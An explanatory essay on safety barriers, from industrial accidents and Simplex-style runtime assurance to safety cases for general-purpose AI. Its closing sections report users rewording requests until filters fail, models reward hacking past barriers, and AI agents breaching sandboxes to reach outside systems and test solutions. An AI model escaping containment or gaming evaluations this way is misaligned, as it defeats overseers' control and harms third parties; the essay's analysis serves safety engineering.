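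The reply works best when the barrier both measures and acts on the dangerous state itself. The vessel's trip measures pressure, so it detects the danger whether electricity or steam supplies the heat, but it acts on only one source of heat. A relief valve acts on the pressure directly. If it can release vapour as fast as 100 kilowatts of heating produces it, the valve protects the vessel against any combination of heaters up to that total power, including ones the designers never considered.

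A safety barrier depends on conditions that an accident can change. The Therac-25's dose chambers gave a low reading when the radiation was highest, so anyone relying on a circuit triggered by that reading needed evidence that it would cross the circuit's threshold before the chambers began to read low. At Macondo, the danger was obvious, but the blowout preventer's ram could not cut the pipe because of the pipe's position. At Fukushima, engineers knew that the reactors needed cooling but had lost the electrical power to cool them.

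The reply also still depends on correct requirements, because somebody has to decide which measurements define the dangerous state and set their limits. Doing this for pressure in a vessel or radiation from a machine is much easier than listing every interaction that could cause harm. Leveson's objection still applies to harms that no sensor can identify.

Leveson objects to safety arguments that treat a component's reliability as proof that the system is safe, but she does not oppose barriers. One lesson she and Turner draw is that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

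### Can safeguards make a system more dangerous?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and whose processes move too fast for people to intervene. Safeguards add parts and connections to such systems, so they can also create new ways for those systems to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan found support for this view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He later argued that backups can also lead people to take less care or run a system harder, because they expect the backups to catch their mistakes.

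The Buncefield switch shows how a safeguard can introduce a hidden fault. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the tank's original switch from the early 1980s could not be checked. The newer switch had a lever that allowed testing but also made it possible to disable the switch by accident. The lever had a disabling position only because the manufacturer had designed the same product to detect low levels as well, which nobody needed on Tank 912.

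Both sides can find support in the two pods on Deepwater Horizon. The duplicated equipment contained several undetected faults, as Perrow would expect. But the second pod probably triggered the ram after the first failed, so the duplication still helped.

Several accidents also involved complacency. At Buncefield, supervisors used the gauge's high-level alarms to control routine filling, and sometimes let the fuel rise past the alarm levels. In Japan, nuclear operators had assumed that a major accident was "simply unthinkable", according to NucNet's *Japan thought major nuclear accident was simply unthinkable, says IAEA Fukushima report*. Neither the regulators nor the government challenged them.

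A numerical safety claim can also make people less likely to suspect a machine. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small position switch, modified it and claimed that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns a few months later, the hospital's staff cited that claim as a reason for not suspecting the machine.

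How much complacency matters depends on how well the barrier works. The vessel's trip has a PFD of 0.0005, so dangerous overheating would have to become more than 2,000 times as frequent to leave the plant worse off than with no trip. A much smaller increase would still invalidate the safety case, because the trip only just meets the plant's target at the present demand rate.

If the trip is out of action half the time without anyone knowing, its PFD is at least 0.5, and complacency cancels the whole benefit if it doubles the demand rate. Perrow and Sagan's objection is therefore strongest against barriers that people trust but do not check, and weak against a simple barrier with good evidence for its PFD, as long as someone also monitors the demands on it.

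### Including people and maintenance in the argument

Another reply to these critics is that the barrier in a safety argument can include people as well as equipment. It can include the technicians who test the equipment, the contractor who installs it and the managers who decide whether the plant may run without it. On this view, the operator at Buncefield defined the barrier too narrowly, and the accident does not show that barrier arguments cannot work.

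This reply is correct in principle, but the operator of Buncefield had already made such claims in writing. Its safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when the new switch arrived in 2004. Auditors checked whether management systems existed but not whether anyone used them. Tank 912 stayed in service from early April 2004 until 1 July even though staff knew its previous switch was broken. Another busy petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a working switch.

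A claim about maintenance therefore needs evidence from the plant. For the vessel's trip, this could come from unannounced inspections that check whether technicians log each time they disable it and keep the heater off while it is disabled. The operator must also have the authority and staff to enforce these rules when production is behind schedule. At Buncefield, supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and sometimes 84 hours in a week, and the amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s.

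Each added claim also makes the barrier argument longer, which reduces its advantage over an argument about the whole plant. To rely on the padlock, the operator needed to show that the manufacturer had explained its purpose, that the contractor had fitted it and that technicians put it back after every test. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below horizontal, so the argument no longer needs those three claims. Replacing a claim about people's behaviour with a physical change, where possible, is usually the better way to account for people in the argument.

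Some organisational claims will remain, because somebody has to inspect the pin and decide what happens when the switch fails. Adding such claims to a safety case cannot test Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in certain systems. But a barrier argument only has to show that accidents are rarer than the tolerable frequency, not that they are impossible.

### What accident reports cannot show

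Accident reports describe barriers that failed, so they don't show how often barriers succeed. Suppose a company runs 1,000 heated vessels for ten years, each with 0.2 demands a year and a trip with a PFD of 0.0005. The trips work on all but one of the 2,000 demands. The one failure leads to a rupture and an investigation, and anyone who studies only investigations will find that the trip failed in every case.

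Successful barriers also change which causes appear in the reports. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 demands come from broken components, and the trip fails on one in 10,000 of these. The other 100 come from unforeseen interactions, and it fails on one in 100. The expected numbers of ruptures are:

| Cause of the demand | Demands | Probability that the trip fails | Expected ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
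| Broken component | 1,900 | 0.0001 | 0.19 |
| Unforeseen interaction | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

Interactions cause only 5 percent of the demands but 84 percent of the ruptures. Leveson could therefore be right that most accidents come from interactions, even if barriers stop the great majority of dangerous situations. The company could still use her finding to decide where to look for further improvements, because most of the remaining risk comes from interactions.

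Leveson also criticizes numerical risk assessments. She says that in 30 years of reading reports and taking part in investigations of accidents involving software, she found in every case an assessment that had convinced decision makers the accident could not occur. This shows that such assessments can be badly wrong, but not how often, because systems that never had an accident may have had similar assessments. In the case of Fukushima, the International Atomic Energy Agency faulted the operator for doing too little of this analysis.

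Leveson's best counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, because its record includes the years without accidents. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the following 54 years it lost no submarine in the programme; at the old rate, it would have lost 18. SUBSAFE accepts only evidence that can be verified by observation, measurement or testing, and excludes predicted probabilities. The record is strong evidence for the programme as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of this rule from everything else that changed.

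To estimate how well barriers work, engineers need records of the times barriers worked when needed. Some industries collect them. In the United States, nuclear operators must report automatic emergency shutdowns of a running reactor to the regulator. Elsewhere, these successes can go unrecorded because nothing seems to have gone wrong. At Buncefield, investigators had to reconstruct how often the gauge had stuck, because supervisors had freed it many times without logging the fault.

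The blown fuses on the Chicago Therac-20 are a rare record of a barrier repeatedly stopping the same fault that later killed people on another machine. They can't be used to calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because nobody counted how often dangerous settings occurred, and some fuses may have blown for other reasons. Fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, but staff treated this as a nuisance. An earlier investigation might have exposed the software fault before it harmed the patients in Tyler.

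## Can a barrier make a machine-learning component safe to use in a physical system?

A barrier can make a machine-learning component safe to use if the barrier can recognise the danger without machine learning and act while recovery is still possible. Engineers can meet both conditions for an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, because the ground does not move and the aircraft can carry a map of it. A self-driving car is harder to protect because its barrier has to find pedestrians, vehicles and debris on the road, and engineers normally use machine learning for that task too.

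### Why a learned component suits a barrier argument

Engineers assure conventional software to a high level by explaining why it behaves safely and checking the explanation against the code. They cannot do this for a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it gives good answers on a set of examples. Its developers hope it will handle similar cases equally well, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no strong method guarantees this. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to particular concepts, but that work is still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

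Neural networks can also fail abruptly. A small picture stuck to a traffic sign can make an image classifier misclassify the sign, and image changes too slight for a person to notice can completely alter its output. Techniques that guarantee stable outputs have so far worked only on fairly simple systems, not on the object detector of a self-driving car.

Road testing is a poor substitute for understanding a self-driving system, because it takes so many miles to show that the system is safe. Human drivers have about one fatal accident in 100 million miles. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that they do better.

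A barrier argument does not require understanding how the network works, because it treats the network as the component to be contained. Engineers have long used similar methods for commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

### The Simplex architecture

The heated vessel's trip protects people by stopping the process, but an aircraft or a moving car still needs a controller. The Simplex architecture therefore adds a simpler controller that can take over from the complex one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and uses list sorting as an example.

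Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

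For a physical system, engineers often cannot tell whether a controller's command is correct. They can still check whether the system could recover after carrying it out. Simplex does this with three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified;
- a simple backup controller, which engineers have verified and which may perform less well;
- a switching rule, which gives control to the backup while it can still recover.

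*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the backup could take over and keep the system within the limits from then on. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because no backup can prevent the crash. A rule that switched to the backup only after the system broke a safety limit would always switch too late.

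The switching rule therefore has to look ahead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a version that checks whether the system would remain safe if the complex controller stayed in control for one more control interval and the backup then took over permanently. If so, the complex controller's command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. The guarantee holds only if the backup and the rule run in every interval, and the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

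Sha therefore asks engineers to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple parts, which form the trusted base, and that these parts run on time and still work under every fault the design assumes. His example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is a sophisticated program written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

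Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and to update the software of running systems. Recent studies use learned components as the complex controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) combines a controller that learned by trial and error with a traditional fallback, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents two applications. According to the second paper, engineers have to design a new switching rule for each application.

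Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when to switch to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) called the switching logic the key challenge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover. The backup takes over unnecessarily if they draw that region too small, and too late if they draw it too large. With Simplex, engineers don't have to verify the network, but they must know the backup's limits accurately, including on a wet road or with a heavy load.

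### Runtime assurance in aircraft

In aviation, engineers call this approach runtime assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, covers it for unmanned aircraft in its guideline F3269, first issued in 2017. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269 as an example of industry support for guarding learned components with conventionally engineered ones.

Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a mechanism that lets the main controller's commands through unchanged unless they would endanger the aircraft. A backup controller may then fly the aircraft in a circle known to be clear of obstacles. A spacecraft's backup may steer it into a safe orbit.

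Hobbs and colleagues list as one advantage of runtime assurance that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. This is true only if the mechanism keeps the system safe whatever the controller does. The braking monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested did not. The proof also applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft behaves very differently. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

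The main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told the pilot to pull up, and his instructor radioed him three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

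The system worked in a real emergency after every barrier that relied on the pilot's response had failed. Its recovery manoeuvre did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, so it could also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. But engineers cannot calculate a PFD from one recovery, and they would also want to know how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

### A braking guard for a car

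Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), and a separate guard applies the brakes if there is an obstacle ahead. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The distance the car needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

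The guard must therefore detect a stationary obstacle more than 43 metres away. It also needs a margin for the time between checks. If it checks ten times a second and the network could be accelerating the car by 3 metres per second every second, the car might be 2 metres closer and slightly faster by the next check, so the guard has to brake when the obstacle is about 46.5 metres away.

The required distance changes a great deal with the conditions:

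| Situation | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 20 metres a second, dry road | 43 metres |
| 20 metres a second, wet road that halves the braking | 77 metres |
| 30 metres a second, dry road | 90 metres |
| 20 metres a second, dry road, a person brakes after two seconds | 73 metres |

If the guard can detect obstacles reliably only up to 30 metres away, the car will still be moving at about 12.6 metres a second when it hits one. The guard makes the crash less severe but does not prevent it. With the same sensor, the car could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 16 metres a second or less.

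The guard must also avoid false alarms. It checks ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car will brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving.

### When the guard itself has to see

The arithmetic of braking is simple enough to verify, but deciding whether there is an obstacle 43 metres ahead is much harder. A guard that relies on the network's perception of the road will miss any pedestrian the network misses. Jackson and colleagues note that in the usual Simplex design, only the controller has a simple counterpart. Both controllers use the same software to interpret the sensors, so that software belongs to the trusted base.

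Giving the guard its own simple vision system does not easily solve this. Jackson and colleagues want a guard to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions), but they argue that a conventional guard for a self-driving car cannot be all three at once. On a snowy day, a guard that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, will brake for snowflakes if it brakes for any nearby reflection. It may ignore a motorcycle if it ignores everything that fills less than a tenth of its view. Software that can distinguish snow from a motorcycle is complicated, perhaps too complicated to verify.

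Many cars already have a simpler guard, automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a US rule will require it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent collisions from the side at junctions. Emergency braking also does not address harms without a collision, such as the dozens of cases San Francisco reported in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews. It can therefore support a claim about some forward collisions, but not the whole safety case for a self-driving car.

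One argument for simple guards is that they may not need to recognise every kind of accident. In the last second before a collision, a car can do little except brake or swerve, whatever the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a guard acceptable in principle, provided engineers can show that it will always choose the right response and carry it out properly.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two, and finally classified her as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path.

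At 20 metres a second, the speed in the braking example, a car travels 112 metres in 5.6 seconds, well over twice the distance it needs to stop. The last classification came 1.2 seconds before the impact, or 24 metres away at that speed, which was too late. A guard that did not need to know what the object was could have used the earlier detections. It would still have needed to predict that she would be in the car's path, and engineers use machine learning to predict how people move.

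The car had no such guard because its automatic braking was disabled. The remaining barrier was the human operator in the driver's seat, who did not prevent the collision. A person is a weak barrier in this role. Jackson and colleagues cite people's tendency to lose attention when watching for rare events. If an operator looks away from the road a tenth of the time, the PFD of this barrier is at least 0.1, before counting slow reactions. The safety case for a road test therefore needs evidence of how operators behave after the car has driven for hours without a mistake.

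### Narrower conditions and different sensors

Changing what the system does can avoid the problem of perception. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, and ordinary navigation equipment can check that without machine learning. A driverless shuttle can run on its own fenced track instead of sharing the road with pedestrians. In both cases the safety argument can rest on a conventional guard, but the machine can do less than it otherwise could.

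When the machine must share the road, engineers can divide its operating conditions into narrow groups and build a guard for each. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest radar with emergency braking for dense traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed reduction for highways. Each guard's task is easier, so it should raise fewer false alarms and respond less harshly. Another component then has to recognise which conditions apply and select the matching guard. This component also needs high assurance, even though its task looks fairly simple, because if the traffic guard is selected on a highway, the car may detect obstacles too late.

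Engineers can also give the guard different sensors from the main system, or different software to interpret the sensor data. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict how each will move, but the guard can treat both as solid objects and keep a safe distance from them. As with separately written programs, nobody can show how much such diversity helps in a given case, because some scenes are hard for every sensor and every network. New kinds of difficult scene also keep turning up. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt, for example, that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi.

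They therefore recommend using learned guards to reduce the number of demands on a conventional one. For example, the main system might be about to drive over an object it has classified as a cardboard box. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car violently. A learned guard between the two could change lanes early as a precaution, so that the emergency brake isn't needed.

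Suppose the main system causes one emergency in 100 hours and the safety system resolves 95 percent of them. The emergency brake must then act once in 2,000 hours. If the safety system actually resolves only 80 percent, the brake must act once in 500 hours, and crashes become four times as frequent if its PFD stays the same. The argument still relies on a claim about a learned component, but engineers can test a claim of 95 percent far more easily than one of 99.9999 percent. The brake must still handle the emergencies that reach it, and these may well be the hardest ones.

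### Certified Control

Jackson and colleagues propose another solution that, like Sha's sorting example, relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In their design, the main controller has to supply evidence, called a certificate, that its next action is safe. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the check fails.

Suppose the car wants to continue straight ahead. Each lidar reflection shows that nothing blocked the laser between the car and the point where it was reflected. The controller selects a set of these points across the lane, leaving out those that it thinks are snowflakes. The monitor then checks that:

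- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the points extend to the edges of the lane, and to the top and bottom of the space the car needs;
- no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size.

If the certificate passes the check, no object both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The lidar unit digitally signs its readings, so the controller can omit points but cannot invent them. If the controller wrongly omits the points on a fallen branch, the resulting gap makes the check fail.

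The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles, and used plastic cables to represent branches. The monitor rejected the certificate and prevented the car from driving on.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller's part of the task had 2,162. The researchers wrote only 98 of the controller's lines, about three times the length of the monitor, but a proof of the whole would also have had to cover the two software libraries that supplied the rest. Jackson and colleagues note that verifying the seL4 kernel, which has about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years. They proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the reasoning about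 gaps for up to 100 points.

The proof covers a limited property. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The certificate also describes the lane at only one moment, so it does not rule out a collision with a pedestrian who is about to step into it. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules for crossing traffic, but those rules would need evidence about how other road users move.

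The monitor also stops the car when the road is clear but a fault prevents the controller from producing a good certificate. The paper acknowledges that this is a problem where stopping is itself risky. The approach also assumes that the controller can justify its decisions with evidence that a simple program can check, which may not be possible for a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. A few scenes with a model car show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail on a real road.

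### What a safety case with a monitor has to claim

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out a template for such arguments in a report for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. Their example is a sensor that uses machine learning to recognise objects. The table applies their four main claims to the car:

| Claim | What engineers would have to show for the car |
|---|---|
| The learned component has a stated property | The network detects a stated share of obstacles in the intended conditions |
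| The guards detect when the system is leaving its safe range | They notice unsuitable conditions or a doubtful output early enough |
| The recovery action works | The car can slow down or stop safely from any state in which a guard may act |
| Together, these are enough for the required safety property | The guards cover the network's dangerous failures, and no shared cause disables both |

The template has three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks whether the component is working in suitable conditions. For example, a light sensor can show that it is too dark to fly a drone. A health guard looks for signs that the component is unreliable at that moment. One way to do this is to change the input slightly many times and measure how often the network still gives the same answer. A behaviour guard checks whether the inputs and outputs stay within permitted limits.

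No single guard is enough. A network can give the same wrong answer to every slightly altered picture of an object it has never seen, so the health guard would not detect the error. Bloomfield and colleagues also describe networks trained to output a confidence value. This can reveal unfamiliar conditions, but the value is not a probability, so engineers have to determine by testing how low it may fall before the guard should act, and repeat the tests whenever the network changes.

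They advise against machine learning in the guards because the guards need more assurance than the sensor. The template leaves it to other parts of the safety case to address attacks by intelligent adversaries and the handover to a human driver. It also has a gap that better engineering of the guard may not close, because a tiny change in a network's input can change its output sharply while keeping it within the permitted range. For example, if a sensor switches between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", a behaviour guard may not react because both outputs are permitted.

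When one sensor and its monitor are not good enough, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest combining several. If five sensors are each right 90 percent of the time and fail independently, a majority of them is right 99.1 percent of the time. But if some condition, such as an object missing from all their training data, makes all five wrong in 2 percent of scenes, the majority can be right at most 98 percent of the time.

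The figures available in 2021 were far from what a safety case needs. One widely used detector found 87 percent of traffic lights in a test. Bloomfield and colleagues took a record of a self-driving car giving up control 110 times in 1.4 million miles, and suggested that a developer might claim from it, with 95 percent confidence, at most 89 crashes per million miles. Conventional cars in the United States had about two. The figure of 89 is an upper limit rather than a measured crash rate, and Bloomfield and colleagues described such example claims as speculative.

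On those numbers, a guard with a PFD of about 0.02 would bring the claim down to the human level, and engineers build far more reliable barriers than that. But the guard would have to achieve this PFD across every kind of crash in the total, including the junction crashes that emergency braking does not prevent.

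## Can a barrier carry the safety argument for a general-purpose AI system?

A barrier can carry the safety argument for some uses of a general-purpose AI system, but probably not all. The argument is strongest when the harm takes a form a simple check can recognise, such as a payment or a connection to an outside network, and when stopping the system hurts nobody. It is weakest when the harm lies in the meaning of what the system writes, or when somebody is searching for cases the barrier misses.

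Most of these systems are large language models, which are neural networks that can perform many different tasks after training on huge amounts of text. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it run programs, use a web browser or send messages.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

Engineers can try to make an AI component itself safe, or they can design the rest of the system so that the component's failures do no harm. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, recommend looking for ways to make the system safe despite AI failures before trying to make the AI itself safe. They argue that insisting on safe AI constrains the AI and loses some of its benefit, and that the most capable kinds of AI are the hardest to assure.

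Their preferred design would suit the heated vessel. Suppose a neural network controls the heater, but the plant keeps both the old controller and the trip. A monitor returns control to the old controller if the pressure climbs too high. If the network alone would push the pressure to the trip's limit four times a year, and the monitor prevents 95 percent of these cases, the network causes only 0.2 demands a year on the trip. Its mistakes then mostly reduce production, and the plant needs far less evidence about them than about the trip.

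Without an independent trip, this would be a Simplex design, in which the monitor and the old controller have to keep the vessel safe by themselves. Winther and Fredriksen think such a design is workable in many cases, depending on how fast the process can become dangerous.

Winther and Fredriksen also conclude that the network can be allowed to keep learning in service, because their argument makes no assumptions about how the network works. As with runtime assurance in aircraft, this holds only if the barrier can handle every demand the network might cause. The braking monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested could not. Winther and Fredriksen's paper covers only physical systems, where engineers can sometimes build such a barrier.

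Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, extend the case to general-purpose AI. They observe that as AI takes over more of a system's work, developers rely more on alignment (training a model to behave as people intend). They consider the alignment of opaque systems "an intractable problem" and want external checks instead. They argue that training suppresses harmful outputs only imperfectly because a model has a huge number of defects, each very rare.

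Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why external checks are difficult for a general-purpose system. If an AI system has one purpose, such as planning deliveries, engineers can list the possible harms and work out how reliable each part must be. They have no such list for an agent that does whatever a person might do at a computer, and it is often hard to say what a correct result would be. The model can also cause harm while working exactly as designed, for example by helping a criminal find weaknesses in other people's software. Bloomfield and Rushby expect many of the checks to need AI themselves.

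The two approaches can work together, because alignment lowers the demand rate and a barrier lowers the share of demands that lead to harm. If a model attempts something harmful 1,000 times a year and a barrier misses one attempt in 100, ten succeed each year. If alignment training cuts the attempts to ten a year, one succeeds every ten years on average, as long as the remaining attempts are no harder to stop.

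The disagreement is over how much of this reduction a safety case may claim. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from giving the AI component no credit to relying on it fully, and favour the cautious end. Millions of harmless conversations are good evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave when a user tries to provoke it or a new task gives it access to more tools.

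### The barrier's place in the whole argument

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object to assessing a model apart from its use. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They put an ethical argument at the top of the safety case, about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. Under it they put an argument about the whole system, including its operators and any monitors, and under that an argument about each AI model. The argument about a general-purpose model takes a different form from the argument about a model trained for a specific purpose.

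Barriers belong to the middle level. In one example, a monitor stops an AI component from sending unexpectedly large changes of direction to a drone's propellers.

Another example is a satellite that uses a neural network for a specific purpose, detecting wildfires. Its safety requirements are to identify 95 percent of the active fires in its images, locate each within 200 metres, and produce no more false alerts than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. With requirements this specific, a barrier around the network would have a clear task. Nobody can write similar requirements for a chatbot without first deciding what people will use it for.

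Looking at the whole system can also reveal harm that a barrier causes. Habli and colleagues describe an intensive care unit where nurses should have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that blocked every drug without a prescription would enforce the rule perfectly but could delay urgent treatment.

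The structure helps engineers identify which claims they need, but it does not provide the evidence for them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also warn that a safety case can become a paper exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

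### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to rely on proof. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes count as safe, and a verifier to check a proof that the AI system's behaviour will meet the specification in that model.

Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative and class them as fault avoidance, the strategy of keeping faults out of a system altogether. Fault avoidance requires a thorough understanding of the system and its surroundings, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present.

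The verifier does not always need to understand the neural network. It can check the network's answer instead, as the small monitor in Certified Control checks evidence that the road is clear. This answers the objection about the network but not the one about its surroundings. For the heated vessel, the model of the world would have to describe heat, pressure and steel. For an agent that answers a company's email, the model would have to predict what the readers will do, and the specification would have to define which of their actions are harmful. If either the model or the specification is wrong, the email can cause harm even when the proof is valid.

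Bloomfield and Rushby accept that conventional software can check some solutions that AI produces. The proposals are therefore most promising for tasks whose answers it can check, such as making a schedule that must obey fixed rules.

### Demands produced by deliberate search

A person who wants forbidden help from an AI model can reword a request after each refusal and keep using whatever works, whereas blocked outlets and broken thermometers do not adapt to the vessel's trip. When someone adapts like this, the barrier's average PFD is a poor measure of the risk.

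Suppose a filter misses a fraction *q* of harmful requests, and somebody makes *N* different attempts. Even if each attempt is only a random guess, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*:

| Filter's PFD | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

People who learn from each refusal will need fewer attempts to find a gap, and they can use it repeatedly once they have found it. Suppose 100 people a year each make 1,000 attempts against a filter with a PFD of 0.0001. The usual formula predicts 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 harmful answers. But nine or ten of these people will probably find a gap, and if each uses it 20 times before the developer closes it, there will be about 190 harmful answers.

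The developer can limit the search by suspending an account after ten blocked requests. In the example, this would reduce each person's chance of success from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, as long as people cannot easily open new accounts.

The AI system itself can also search for ways past a barrier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns the score without doing what the developers intended. If getting past a barrier raises the score, training can make the model better at it, even though nobody wanted this. The model may then make thousands of attempts during normal training.

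The designers of the intrinsic safety barrier avoided this kind of difficulty by assuming that the maximum voltage was always present. A safety argument that covers deliberate search for a way past the barrier needs a similar worst-case claim that holds for every sequence of actions, as in Rushby's formula for a safety kernel. A network with no physical connection to the outside comes close to meeting that standard. Random tests cannot show that a filter trained on examples meets it.

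### Isolation from outside systems

Developers train and test models in sandboxes, restricted environments meant to prevent unauthorised contact with other systems. The hazard is fairly easy to specify, because any such contact counts. There is also a safe state, since stopping a training run costs money but rarely hurts anyone. Isolation therefore looks like the best candidate for a barrier argument, but it failed several times in 2026.

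In July, agents built by the AI company OpenAI left their restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they accessed solutions to the test there. Relying on the barrier had meant assuming, wrongly, that the agents and the barrier would not fail together. As in the Triton attack, the source of the danger also defeated the protection, but this time the source was the agents that the barrier was meant to contain.

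OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had also left some runs in which models used tools unmonitored, and had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Once the agents were outside, only Hugging Face's own security could stop them. A developer cannot vouch for the security of every other company's systems, so its safety case should not depend on that security.

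Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had also reached real systems during misconfigured evaluations. In those evaluations, the barrier was not in the state the safety argument assumed, much like the switch at Buncefield that was missing its padlock.

The same premise proved false at OpenAI on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the live internet from an environment that was supposed to have none. A month earlier, OpenAI had described new controls designed so that no single compromise could open a route to the internet. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October.

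OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxes alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of isolation and a policy of training frontier models, its most capable ones, without live internet access. The company also has its strongest models continuously attack the containment. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that these models had found gaps.

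If a model may deliberately search for a barrier's weaknesses, such attacks are better evidence than random tests. But they show only how the containment performs against the models that attacked it. A more capable model may be outside the barrier's design basis, just as a more powerful heater left the vessel's trip too little time to act. The developer therefore has to repeat the work for each new model, and the containment is untested against that model until the model first attacks it.

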